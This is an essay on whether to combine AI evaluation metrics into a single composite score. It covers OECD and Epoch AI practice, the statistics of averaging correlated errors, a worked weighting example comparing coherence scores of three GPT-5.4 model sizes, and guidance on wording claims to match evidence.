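People who build composite indicators have argued for decades about whether to combine indicators into a single score. The OECD handbook describes one camp that favors a single score because it believes the score summarizes reality and attracts the attention of the media and policymakers. The other camp would stop at a good set of indicators because it considers the weights used to combine them arbitrary.

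The strongest practical argument for a single score is that choosing a model means ranking it above the others, even when the metrics disagree. But for a company deciding which model to deploy, this argument supports a score that uses the company's own weights, and published composite scores usually use weights chosen by someone else.

A composite score can also track progress for longer than one test can. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into its capabilities index partly so that it can compare models across periods in which individual benchmarks become too easy. Coherence tests could also become too easy, since scores on many of them are already close to 100%. But a composite can hide what changed. Turning reasoning on raises the full-size GPT-5.4's raw average on the three ladder metrics by only 3.3 points, while strict monotonicity rises by 17.3 points and the share of significant trends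 falls by 10.9.

In a later publication, the OECD accepts that composite indexes are easier to interpret than many separate indicators, but warns that users often misread them when they can't see how they were built. Epoch AI addresses this by showing which score on each benchmark corresponds to a given index value. It also publishes separate indexes for areas such as mathematics, so readers can see whether a model's strengths are uneven. Researchers reporting a coherence index could likewise state, for example, how many cycles per 1,000 triples a typical model with a given score produces.

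The statistical argument is that averaging cancels noise. Suppose k metrics measure the same thing, each with an error of standard deviation s, and any two errors have a correlation of r. The error of their average has a standard deviation of

s × √((1 + (k − 1)r) / k).

With four metrics and an s of 4 points, the error of the average falls to 2 points if the metrics' errors are independent, but only to 3.2 if r is 0.5. The three ladder metrics come from the same curves, so an unlucky choice of ladders could affect all three. If the metrics measure different things, the average can still be precise, but it estimates a mixture of those things.

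A single combined score seems justified without reference to a particular use when the metrics are meant to measure the same requirement, they mostly rank the models alike, and reasonable changes in scoring reverse few pairs of models. Several transitivity tests on different subset sizes would probably qualify. Transitivity and negation agreement would not, since they were almost uncorrelated across the ten models that Liu and colleagues tested. There is no established cut-off for "mostly alike", so the report should give the number of reversed pairs and let readers judge.

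### A model report on three sizes of GPT-5.4

The following example applies the checklist to scores that Ajayi and colleagues published. The weights and composites are new calculations made after the scores were known.

The purpose is to compare Nano, Mini and the full-size model on one requirement, that a model should not choose an option less often when the option improves. All three models run with reasoning off and at temperature zero.

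| Metric | Better direction | Coin flips | Nano | Mini | Full size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict monotonicity | Higher | 0.2% | 25.3% | 54.1% | 41.3% |
| Isotonic R² | Higher, if the curve rises | Below 0.55 | 0.853 | 0.932 | 0.880 |
| Significant rising trend | Disputed; higher counts as better here | 5% | 86.1% | 82.3% | 77.2% |

Mini dominates the full-size model, so no positive weights on these three metrics can rank the full-size model above it. Nano is last on strict monotonicity and R² but first on the trend test, so its overall rank rises as that test gets more weight. The next table gives the trend-test weight at which Nano overtakes each of the other models, with the remaining weight split equally between strict monotonicity and R².

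| Scale | Nano overtakes full size | Nano overtakes Mini |
|---|---|---|
| Raw scores, with R² multiplied by 100 | 51% | 83% |
| Min–max across all 16 configurations | 45% | 82% |
| Min–max across these three models | 31% | 70% |

With equal weights, the full-size model is therefore second on two of the scales and Nano is second on the third. Without the trend test, the order is Mini, full-size, Nano at any positive weights. Pairwise majority also gives that order, while mean rank puts Mini first and ties the other two.

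The published table has no confidence intervals. Mini leads the full-size model by 12.8 points on strict monotonicity and by 5.1 on the trend test. If all the curves from a ladder passed or failed together, the standard errors of these gaps could be as large as 7 and 6 points. The actual errors are probably smaller, because both models faced the same ladders, but the lead on the trend test might not hold on a new set of ladders. Resampling whole ladders would settle this, but it requires the results for each ladder.

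The comparison covers one family of models and doesn't test for cycles, sensitivity to rewording or exploitability. The dominance also depends on which metrics are included. Adding direct comparisons would end it, because the full-size model is slightly better at them (99.0% to 98.4%). If the other three metrics shared the remaining weight equally, direct comparisons would still need more than about 93% of the weight for the full-size model to lead on a raw average.

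### From the results to a headline

Oh (2026), in *Position*, argues that the wording of a claim should match its evidence. When a paper calls a model "state-of-the-art", readers may assume that it wins by a meaningful margin, wins on most tasks and would keep its lead if a few tasks were removed. Oh tested these three assumptions on pairs of leading models from ten public leaderboards. At least one assumption failed in 39% of pairs on the most stable leaderboard and in 75% on the least stable. Two of the leaderboards covered the same forecasting models and datasets but used different error measures, and the failure rate was 62% with absolute error and 75% with squared error.

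Oh agrees that averages help to identify good models but denies that they justify claims of general superiority. This is a reply to the objection that practitioners only need to know which model is best on average. Oh suggests using phrases such as "ranks first on this benchmark" and reporting win rates and effect sizes with them, since readers may still read too much into "ranks first".

Oh's tests are less useful for a composite of only a few metrics. On the raw average, the full-size GPT-5.4 leads Nano by 68.8 to 65.6 and passes all three tests. Its average lead is about 0.26 standard deviations of the per-metric gaps, above Oh's threshold of 0.2, and it wins on two of the three metrics, above the threshold of 60%. Removing strict monotonicity alone puts Nano ahead, but that is a third of the metrics, and Oh calls a lead fragile only if removing a fifth or less reverses it. No composite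 with fewer than five metrics can fail that test. Naming the metric whose removal reverses the pair is more informative.

An accurate summary of the GPT-5.4 results would be: "With reasoning off, GPT-5.4 Mini scored higher than the full-size GPT-5.4 on three measures of how consistently it responds when an option improves, but the ranking of the smaller Nano depends on how the measures are weighted." Because this sentence names the setting, the models and the requirement, readers are unlikely to apply the result to AI models in general. The headline "Bigger AI models are less coherent" would be misleading. Nano is the smallest of the three and has the lowest strict monotonicity, so even these scores don't show a steady decline with size.
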